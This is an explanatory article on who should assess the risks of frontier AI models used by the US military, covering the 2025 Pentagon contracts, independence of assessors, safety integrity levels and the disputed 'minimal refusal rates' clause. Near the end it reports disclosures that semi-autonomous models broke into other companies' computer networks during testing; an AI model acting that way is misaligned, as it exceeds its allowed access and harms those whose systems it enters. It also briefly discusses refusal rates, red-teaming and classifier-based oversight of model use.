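# Should AI companies assess the risks of their own technology for the military?

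## Who assesses the risks of military AI, and what an assessment is

A risk assessment of a military AI system is an evidence-based judgement of how the system can fail or cause harm in military use, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Defence ministries have long assessed aircraft and missiles this way, and they now also have to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The company that trains and sells a frontier model is called its developer, or lab. Most of its customers are civilians.

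Suppose a ministry is about to use a commercial model to summarise intelligence reports or draft options for an operation. In DefenseScoop's 2025 article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expected both uses and warned of serious consequences when models make things up. The ministry would want to know how often that happens, on what kinds of question, and whether an analyst would notice. The seller's staff are best placed to answer because they trained the model, ran the first tests on it and have watched it fail, but they also gain if the ministry buys it. Should the ministry ask them, and how far should it rely on their answer?

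Most public documentation on assessing the risks of military AI comes from the United States, particularly the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

### How commercial models came into military use

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from warfighting and intelligence to logistics, according to contract papers described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a hub where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. A month later the Secretary of Defense ordered every part of the department to become "AI first", in a strategy that put speed ahead of most other aims. *Artificial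 Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the order.

Most of the companies' models reached classified networks later. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was still the only one on those networks, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put the products of eight companies on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The eight did not include Anthropic, which was by then in dispute with the department over limits on use. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what the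 military would do with the tools on these networks. Assessors outside the department cannot test a model for a use they do not know about.

### Measuring, forecasting and deciding

People use "risk assessment" for three tasks that need different skills and different authority.

Measuring means finding out what an existing system does. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. To measure such a system, testers show it images whose contents they already know, then count its hits, misses and false alarms. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI, lists accuracy, precision and recall among the measures. If the test images contain 100 vehicles and the system flags 90 objects, 80 of which are vehicles, its precision, the share of flags that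 are right, is 80/90, or about 89%. Its recall, the share of the vehicles it found, is 80%.

Risk forecasting means predicting what dangers later models or features will bring. There may be nothing to test yet, so the forecaster has to reason from trends, early versions and guesses about how people will use the finished product. The July 2025 contracts called for such forecasts from the four companies. A bad forecast may go undetected until the predicted model exists, which makes forecasts harder to check than measurements that a doubter can repeat the same week.

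Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires authority more than technical skill. Somebody has to set a risk threshold, the level of risk above which the ministry must act or may not use the system, and take responsibility for it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) explains that the American rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reserve this decision for senior officials, who must approve such a weapon before formal development and fielding.

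Measuring a risk is easily confused with deciding whether it is tolerable. A recall of 80% may be good enough in a tool that suggests which images an analyst should open first, but it would be alarming in a tool that tells a commander a building is empty. More testing will not settle which use is tolerable. When a developer reports that a model is "safe", its staff have measured something and then applied a threshold, very often one they chose themselves. A ministry that accepts this description is also accepting the threshold.

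Armed forces use a formal process called test and evaluation to check that a system works and is acceptably safe in its intended use. Developmental testing is done during engineering to find faults while designers can still fix them. In operational testing, the kind of people who will use the system try it in realistic conditions. American operational testers judge whether a system is effective (a unit can do its job with it), suitable (troops can operate and maintain it), survivable under attack and, in the case of weapons, lethal. Test and evaluation is mostly measurement, and it provides the evidence an official uses to make a decision.

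### Developers, customers and third parties

In a self-assessment, the developer assesses its system. In a customer assessment, the government body that buys or will use the system assesses it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is a body that doesn't build, sell or buy the system. Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found governments trying all three by testing in house, turning to outside providers, and relying more directly on suppliers.

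In 2025, DefenseScoop asked the four companies how they had tested their models for the Pentagon. Three did not reply. An Anthropic official gave no details of tests with or for the department, but cited the company's own safety testing, a certificate for its management of AI, and public rankings in which Claude resisted manipulation well. This evidence is relevant to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how Claude handles an intelligence report.

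Customer assessments can be narrow as well. The Pentagon cleared ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testing normally checks whether intruders can get in or data can leak out, not whether the model's answers are right. The British Ministry of Defence has tried a broader assessment with its AI Model Arena, a pilot that began in November 2025. The ministry can use this standard platform to compare models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It developed the platform with a private company, Advai, so even a customer assessment may depend on outside expertise.

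The developer knows how it trained the model and what went wrong along the way, while the customer knows the missions, the secret data and the people who will read the output. A third party has to obtain both kinds of knowledge. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, in which an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks it which units will be in difficulty over the next 60 days, and it produces an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained. A developer that tests on public data would be unlikely to find this hazard, because it arises from the customer's files.

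This is one reason Shanahan wanted the companies to share their internal test results and the government to run its own tests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, puts more weight on independent assessment, which she describes as a long-standing core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She regards developers' reports on their own products as a conflict of interest. Goussac and Boulanin take a position close to both. They argue that a state cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances, and needs either its own expertise or an outside evaluator it trusts.

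### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test than a missile

A missile behaves predictably under the same inputs and conditions, so engineers can repeat their measurements and learn from a limited number of trials. If testers run 300 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. The inference holds as long as the next use resembles the trials and the next missile resembles the ones they fired. Both conditions are doubtful for a general-purpose model.

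The model has many uses. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, built an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. For the White House's World Cup task force, it built a tool that cut the time needed to write a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A separate Army chatbot answers recruiters' questions about waivers. These examples all come from a single MeriTalk conference report. A model's success on a test of recruitment rules is almost no evidence of how it would perform in cyber defence. According to the GAO, the department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, though many of these do not involve frontier models.

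A language model's outputs also vary, because it usually picks its words partly at random. The same question can get different answers, and a slight rewording can change the answer more. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, and opacity among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Engineers can often trace a missile's miss to a faulty part, but they may be unable to explain why a model with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave a wrong answer. Without an explanation, they have no good way to guess where the next wrong answer will come.

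Test results go out of date sooner when models change often. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month and maybe every week. He was arguing for several suppliers instead of one, but the same pace of change affects testing. Even a small change can matter. In 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, and Khlaaf traced the episode to a revised system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question. A test from the week before would not have covered the chatbot with its revised instructions.

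The Pentagon's testers had anticipated much of this. Their February 2025 guidebook recommends that test teams join a project while the developer is still shaping the system. That is difficult with a commercial model, which the developer has usually finished before the military asks for it. The department had excluded generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from its December 2024 manual until test procedures matured, and the guidebook left the subject to a later edition. Five months after publishing the guidebook, the department signed the contracts with the four companies.

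According to Goussac and Boulanin, procurement officials can either wait until somebody shows that a system meets established safety and security standards, or look for new standards that suit the technology. The pressure for speed favours the second option, so it matters who writes the new standards.

### Five questions about independence

How free an assessor is to find fault depends on more than whether it is a developer, a customer or a third party. A ministry's test team may report to the official who championed the purchase, and an outside firm may rely on the developer's fees. Five questions help judge how independent an assessor is.

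1. Who chooses the assessor? A developer that picks its own reviewer can pass over the strict ones. A customer may have a stake too. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, leads the adoption of AI and also oversees its responsible use. Its Responsible AI Division had the job of speeding up adoption by means of rigorous assessment, officials told the GAO. The two aims can coexist, until a rigorous assessment gives a reason to slow down.

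2. Who pays? An assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be agreeable. Money also decides how much anyone can examine. The Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

3. Who controls access? An assessor without a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, can put questions to it and read the answers, but cannot inspect or alter its workings. Shanahan thought that possession of the weights would let the government do a great deal more. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. Access matters in the other direction as well: the Pentagon's 2024 manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that nobody can tune a system to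 the exam.

4. Who may publish? Readers can check an assessment only if they can see it. In 2025 the Pentagon declined to tell reporters whether or how it had vetted the four companies' models before it awarded the contracts. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the contract papers, more than 400 pages, many of them with heavy redactions (passages that the government had removed). Some secrecy is unavoidable in military work. Shanahan's own practice as an official was to keep sensitive details back and still talk in public about how his centre tested its systems.

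5. What follows an adverse finding? If senior officials withhold their approval under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon may not go forward. Other findings bind nobody. The GAO surveyed ten officials from ten military AI projects, and six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Those guidelines are a memo and not a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out to KJZZ. The GAO has no power to compel either. In the same review it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out recommendations on AI that the GAO had already made.

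## The 2025 Pentagon contracts that asked AI companies for risk forecasts

Official announcements in 2025 presented the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI mainly as a way to get advanced AI into military use. The Pentagon also wanted the four companies to predict the dangers of coming models, advise it on AI strategy and teach its staff, according to papers The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and reported on in September 2026. The Intercept linked to copies posted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit.

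### The form of the agreements and the money

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards, starting with OpenAI's. HigherGov, a website that compiles procurement records, lists the start date of that award as 16 June 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a promise of partnerships with other frontier companies within weeks. CDAO (2025) announced all four awards together on 14 July.

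Sources describe the legal form of the awards differently. DefenseScoop described them as contracts under which the Pentagon orders work as needed. Anthropic called its award a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, and HigherGov lists OpenAI's as the same type. An other transaction agreement is a flexible form of US contract, used for prototypes, that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. OpenAI's agreement, for example, is exempt from federal cost accounting standards.

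Each agreement is worth at most $200 million. A HigherGov record last modified in March 2026 lists only about $2 million as committed to OpenAI. OpenAI had earned more, $3.5 million, from a contract to train Cyber Command staff on AI, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Poulson also found fake entries in official procurement databases, so their figures deserve some caution. Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million would have been only 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time, and observed that the company was clearly expecting further contracts. If so, the prospect of later sales is far more likely to bias a risk forecast than the fee for producing it.

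### What the companies agreed to do

The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Threat ideation is brainstorming about how somebody could do harm. The Pentagon reasoned in the contracts that "Frontier AI labs have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of developments. The companies could therefore help the department understand and reduce the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" and avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf called the claim about the labs' skill dubious.

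This wording covers at least two kinds of danger. An adversary might get hold of a model that finds software flaws faster than American defenders can repair them, or the Pentagon's own model might mislead the analyst who relies on it. The Intercept read the clause in the second sense, as a duty to predict the dangers of the companies' own products. Anthropic's 2025 announcement was closer to the first. In it, the company promised to work with defence experts to anticipate and counter adversarial uses of AI, drawing on its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities". (The phrase is very close to the one in the contracts, and it is unclear whose wording came first.) A company can forecast what adversaries will do without admitting any weakness in its product, and the forecast may even help to sell it, whereas a forecast that its own next model will mislead analysts would probably hurt sales. The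 clause seems broad enough that a company could satisfy it with forecasts about adversaries alone.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an invented crisis. In one such crisis, a model that summarises intelligence might start to leave out reports from a particular region. The officers would have to say when they would notice, and the engineers would have to say what could have caused it. Neither group could easily answer both questions alone, so this is probably the duty that makes best use of what each side knows. However, the value of an exercise depends heavily on who writes the scenario, because a company that helped to choose it could steer the exercise towards failures it already knows how to handle.

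The companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, on current and likely future applications, and on how they expect frontier AI to develop. Google would also brief it on the AI tactics and techniques of America's adversaries. Some of the briefings would be classified. A developer is well placed to predict what its next model will do, since it may already be training it. But such a prediction is also close to a sales pitch, because an official who hears that next year's model will be able to plan supply convoys has a reason to set aside money for it.

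All four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and Google also agreed to "inform" the department's AI strategy more generally. According to the contracts, the comments are meant to ensure that AI capabilities "can be delivered and scaled" to meet the needs of troops. Advice to adopt less AI, or to adopt it later, would fit poorly with that purpose.

The companies were to give presentations at technical meetings, and Google was to lead several seminars on the responsible deployment of AI. The Pentagon needs people who understand these models, and few outside the industry can teach the subject. But officials who later judge a supplier's claims about risk may have learned from that supplier what responsible deployment means.

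### What the companies receive

The Pentagon also approved the companies to receive sensitive material, which could include briefings on military missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets for military uses. A benchmark dataset is a set of test tasks, usually with known answers, used to compare models. Anthropic expected to build prototypes by training its models further on the department's data, and to exchange performance data and operational feedback.

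Some of this is worth sharing, because the briefings could teach developers part of what they don't know about military missions. But the briefings were meant for more than risk work. Under the contracts, the mission and threat briefings could also inform the "development / release of technologies", and the Pentagon hoped that the whole exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A company that knows a customer's missions and future plans can build what the customer will want. CDAO presented this as a benefit in its 2025 announcement, saying that the partnerships would help the companies understand and address national security needs.

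The benchmark datasets pose a separate problem because a developer that has the test tasks can tune its model to them, even by accident. The 2024 manual's rule on unseen test data did not cover generative AI. The department could still keep a second set of tasks private, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

### Seller, adviser and assessor

Suppose one of the four companies is about to finish a new model. Its forecasters conclude that the model will be much more persuasive than the last one, and that officers will therefore trust its mistakes more often. As an assessor, the company should report this to the Pentagon. As an adviser on strategy, it should probably recommend a delay, at least for uses in which a mistake could kill someone. As a seller, it wants the Pentagon to move to the new model before a competitor's is ready.

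The third role can affect the other two even if nobody lies. The forecasters have to choose which risks to study, how far ahead to look, and whether to call a danger "possible" or "likely", and they can defend a range of answers to each. They may also know that colleagues are negotiating the next contract.

CDAO, the office that receives the forecast, has a mission to speed up AI adoption. Like the company that writes the forecast, it therefore has some reason to prefer one that reports mild risks.

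Having four companies under similar terms could help, because an official could ask why one forecast left out a danger that the other three named. Comparing the forecasts works less well for dangers that all four companies would rather not discuss, such as a weakness common to every large language model. It also requires someone at the Pentagon with the time and expertise to read four technical forecasts critically.

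### How the Pentagon described its vetting in 2025

Soon after the awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done beforehand to establish that the models could be trusted in military work. A defence official replied by email that, as part of the prototyping, the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of its own uses of the models. The official added that the department was applying "risk management practices" throughout the technology's life, and declined to answer follow-up questions.

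The official was asked about the past but answered mostly about the future. The reply gives no evidence that anyone tested the models before the awards, though someone may have. The official also didn't mention that the companies would be forecasting risks themselves. Jack Shanahan thought the reply was a missed opportunity. He would have liked the official to say that the office would work closely with each company to understand its testing and its red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults).

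Signing first and testing later is defensible because these were agreements to build prototypes, and testers can learn more from a prototype in a military setting than from a general-purpose chatbot. Khlaaf accepted that some research and experimental contracts may not need a risk assessment. She thought these four did, because the Pentagon had announced them as a response to critical national security challenges. She also noted that proper testing usually takes far longer than the department had spent on the contracts.

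The defence also depends on whether the testing has since happened. According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis for tools now used across the Pentagon's classified networks. For unclassified work, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that versions of ChatGPT and Grok became available on 31 August 2026 through GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon planned for more than three million people. Both had cleared a security level for sensitive unclassified data, but that clearance doesn't show how often they give wrong answers. The assessment of "opportunities and risks" that the official promised in 2025 would be more informative about this, but the Pentagon has not published one.

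### Whether anyone has delivered or checked a forecast

The Intercept reported that the contracts required the companies to forecast risks, but it mentioned no finished forecast and no official responsible for checking one. The companies may have submitted detailed studies or only a brief slide presentation. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer questions about their contracts, and OpenAI's reply dealt with limits on the use of its models.

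Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, the items that a company must hand over, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Some of these items could be risk assessments, though they could equally be software. Corporate confidentiality protects the company as well as the state. An unflattering forecast about a commercial product might count as confidential business information even if it contained nothing about military operations.

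The "near-term" models of the 2025 contracts have presumably been released by now, so it should be possible to check any forecasts made about them in the first months. An official could list the dangers that each company predicted, compare them with the faults and misuse that users have since met, and count the dangers the company missed and the predicted ones that never occurred. After a few rounds, the Pentagon would have some evidence about whether to trust the labs' "tradecraft". This works only if the companies wrote down predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, and somebody kept them.

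### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested of the released papers concerns how often an OpenAI model should refuse requests. AI developers train their models to decline some requests. If a model declines 30 out of 1,000, its refusal rate is 3%. Some refusals are safeguards working as intended, but others are mistakes from a military customer's point of view. For example, an officer may have a legitimate reason to ask a question about explosives that a public chatbot would refuse to answer.

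The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. The contract's deliverables include the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines mission models as OpenAI models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not explain what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal rates" to mean that a model would have few safeguards or none.

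OpenAI denied having accepted the wording. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final agreement did not contain it. The government's account changed several times:

- A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
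- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
- Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that it might be a draft, but was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying.
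- Days afterwards the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.
- A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, finally stated that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. But the signatures don't show which text of P00003 the two sides were looking at, and the records office could have sent the wrong file. Evans's denial is also broader than the Pentagon's, because he said that OpenAI had never agreed to such language, while Bliss spoke only of active contracts. The final text would settle the matter, but TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with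 fewer refusals*, which took up the story later in September, noted that OpenAI had not made the complete contract public.

Whatever OpenAI signed, its own explanation has the Pentagon proposing the clause. The customer, at some point, wanted a model that would rarely refuse.

The argument over refusals has drawn attention away from the rest of the deliverable, under which OpenAI tests, evaluates and then refines its own models. The next version of the contract, dated 27 February, keeps the deliverable's heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. OpenAI had described its role similarly from the start. In June 2025 its head of national security policy, Katrina Mulligan, told DefenseScoop that CDAO was creating a framework for using the company's expertise to "develop and test solutions".

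It makes sense for a developer to test what it builds, since engineers need the results to fix problems. Problems arise if no one else tests the model afterwards, or if the developer's test rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to test for minimal refusals. A model would lose as many points for refusing to help with an unlawful strike as for refusing to translate a harmless message. To tell the two apart, someone would have to sort the test requests in advance into those the model should answer and those it shouldn't. That sorting is a decision about acceptable risk, and it would be odd for the company selling the model to make it alone.

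### OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026

The later version extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. Anthropic had refused to sign a similar deal without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was due to move its classified work off the company's models by October 2026, as Vincent reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called his company's deal "definitely rushed".

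Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world. They may well see failures that no test at the company's offices would produce, but they are also there to make the product succeed.

The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. The absence may mean little, because the government had not yet released the other companies' equivalent contracts for classified networks.

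OpenAI published its own account of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day. The company says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model, and is not supplying models with their "guardrails off". It says the models run only in the cloud and its security-cleared safety researchers stay involved. According to OpenAI, this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It verifies this partly with classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers and can flag forbidden ones.

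"Independently" here means independently of the Pentagon. This arrangement is a real check on the Pentagon, and possibly a strong one, because OpenAI can see activity that an outside evaluator cannot. But OpenAI's staff would be judging whether their own filters work, so the company itself would go unchecked. The published clauses require rigorous testing in realistic conditions before anyone uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, under the Pentagon's existing directive on such weapons, but they do not specify who does the testing.

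On 2 March OpenAI added that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group on emerging AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The company listed leaders from the frontier labs, the cloud providers, and the department's policy and operational staff as members, but no outside evaluators.

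## The conflict-of-interest objection and the case for asking developers

Heidy Khlaaf, who worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI before joining the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that trusting AI companies to report the risks of their own products is both a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". The two objections need different remedies. A conflict of interest makes a company's measurements less reliable, which a ministry can address by having someone else repeat them. The objection about democracy would still apply if every company measured perfectly, because it concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) had already set out the reasoning behind both objections in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*.

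### Starr's division between measuring and deciding

Their argument starts from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, and who helped found the mathematical study of risk. In Starr's scheme, engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people a failure would kill, but how many deaths a society will accept in return for electricity is a question about values. He held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with the estimate, and he regarded experts who go on to make the decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

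The estimate can't settle the matter, because harm can be weighed in more than one way and an engineer has no special standing to choose between them. In one of Starr's examples, one person is disabled for a year, or 365 people are disabled for a day each. The two cases are equal on a collective scale, which only adds up the harm. On what Starr called an individual scale, the first is worse, because each further day harms the same person more than the last. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations lean towards the collective view of risk, while democratic governments mix the two.

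Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no legitimate body has decided how much risk is acceptable in military AI. Governments haven't agreed on risk thresholds, so the companies and some AI safety organisations have set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse these groups of biasing their assessments by counting a lead over China as a benefit large enough to justify a good deal of danger. As a result, they argue, company staff decide how many deaths are tolerable.

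Starr, himself a technologist, recommended a threshold for nuclear power. His upper limit was about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Public bodies could have rejected his number, but an official who has no other number will often adopt the expert's.

A company with a 2025 contract keeps to Starr's rule if it forecasts risks for an official who then decides what to do. It breaks the rule if its forecast goes straight into policy because nobody at the Pentagon has the time or knowledge to question it, even if the contract has exactly the same wording. The charge of subverting democracy therefore depends on how the Pentagon uses the forecasts, which is not public. The charge is easier to sustain against a developer that declares its own model safe enough to use.

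Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the thresholds, and they concede that this can take years or decades. Armed forces are already using the models. In the meantime, Khlaaf and Myers West advise keeping the existing military standards. That is sensible for weapons, but it doesn't settle which standard applies to a chatbot that drafts a logistics plan.

### How AI companies use "safety case" and "red-teaming"

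Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the labs of adopting safety engineering terms and changing their meaning. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose a regulator requires that an emergency brake fail no more than once in 10,000 uses. The engineers, who don't set that limit themselves, then list the ways the brake could fail, show how likely each is, and argue that the total stays within the limit.

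Critics say that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a developer set a target for robustness based on a safety case. They object that this is backwards, since a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target, not to produce one. They also criticise company frameworks that promise evidence that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". These frameworks give no number and don't define catastrophe, so it is hard to imagine a test result that would prove the claim wrong.

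The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and respond. AI companies use the term for attacks on a model, after which they adjust its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think this is closer to what engineers call stress-testing, but without the context needed to make the results meaningful. They compare it with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Trying to make a model write insults doesn't test how well it picks out targets.

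Khlaaf and Myers West worry that officials who manage risk will see a familiar term and assume that the document meets the standard the term usually implies. This is plausible, though they give no example of an official who was misled this way. The labs also have a partial defence, because some dangers of a general-purpose model, such as its usefulness to a criminal who writes malicious software, don't belong to any single application, and a safety case for one application would miss them. Khlaaf and Myers West classify these dangers as misuse rather than safety. They accept that systematic safety methods can improve tests of what models can do, and cite Khlaaf's earlier work on models that write code.

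### How much testing a safety level requires

A numerical threshold makes a safety claim checkable. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use for critical systems. Each level limits how often a system may fail when it is called on. The first two columns here follow their table, and the third is calculated from them.

| Safety Integrity Level | Probability of failure on demand | Trials without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the upper limit |
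|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 0.01% or more, testers need enough trials that a system with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − 0.0001)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = 29,956, or about 30,000. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same number. If one trial fails, testers need about 47,400 trials in total.

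A computer can put 30,000 questions to a model and mark the answers quickly if each question has a known answer, but a summary of an intelligence report has no known answer to mark it against. An analyst who needs ten minutes to check each summary would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to check 30,000 of them, and strictly speaking would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model. These numbers are the same whether the assessor is the developer, the Pentagon or a university, so the table gives no reason to prefer an outside assessor. It does count against anyone who claims the highest level on the basis of a few hundred tests.

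The assessor's interests can affect how answers are marked. Suppose the model has passed 29,000 trials and then leaves one unit's position out of a summary. The marker can call the summary "incomplete" and let the run continue, or call it "wrong" and add many thousands of trials. A marker whose employer is waiting to ship the model has a reason to call it "incomplete".

Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that, judging by published results, the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical military support. She was very likely right about the stricter levels. But somebody still has to decide which level, if any, a summarising tool needs, and under Starr's distinction that decision is political.

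Khlaaf and Myers West reject human error rates as a benchmark because models fail in different and less predictable ways. They have a point, since a faulty model can repeat the same mistake across a thousand reports in a morning, faster than any analyst could. But a commander choosing between the model and an analyst needs to know which makes more mistakes, because a threshold that ignores human error rates could keep the worse of the two in use.

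### How an interested assessor can mislead

A forecast can mislead an official through its choice of risks, even if every sentence in it is true. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have focused on risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks". An official who is briefed on rogue superintelligence may have no time left to ask how often the current model gets place names wrong.

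The choice of tests can have the same effect. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West cited evidence that general-purpose models did poorly in languages other than English, especially Arabic. The Israeli military was nevertheless using such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza as part of its targeting. A developer that had tested its model only in English would not have revealed the problem, even if it had reported the results truthfully.

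Developers also have freedom in how they word their findings. They can write "We found no evidence of deception" after three tests or three thousand, and "unlikely" can mean one chance in five or one in a million. Asking for numbers instead removes some of this freedom.

Silence is the hardest of these to detect, because an unfavourable result a company withholds looks the same from outside as a test it never ran. Khlaaf and Myers West note that corporate secrecy and military classification together make this worse. An outsider may be unable to tell which of the two accounts for a missing result.

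A developer has an obvious motive to understate risk in order to sell its product, but it can also gain by overstating risk. If people believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they may conclude that the company's product is powerful, that America should get it before China does, and that governments should listen to the few people who understand it. A company can do both in one document by being alarming about the next decade and reassuring about this year's error rates. The two biases don't cancel out, because they concern different dangers.

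However, a warning that helps the company may also be correct. The 2025 paper treated the idea that models might act autonomously and do harm as speculative. By September 2026, Khlaaf was citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that semi-autonomous models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. She took the disclosures as grounds to doubt that the companies were fit to help build guardrails, but they are also evidence that this risk was real. It would have been wrong to dismiss the subject because the labs had an interest in raising it.

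Outside assessors can have interests too. A research group known for finding dangers gains little from reporting that it found none. Field experiments with pollution auditors in India offer better evidence than intuition about how strongly a developer's interests distort its findings.

### What a developer can offer

The same disclosures show what developers can contribute. The break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, and an outside evaluator who received the finished model might never have seen them. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts are based on similar reasoning.

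Suppose a lab notices in January that a half-trained model is finding software flaws much faster than its predecessor did. The lab plans to give the model to outside testers in May and release it in June. If the lab warns the Pentagon in January, defenders have five months to repair their systems before the model, or a rival's equivalent, is in general use, but if they have to wait for the outside testers, they have one month at most. The lab's warning may well be worth more than an impartial one four months later, even if it is somewhat biased.

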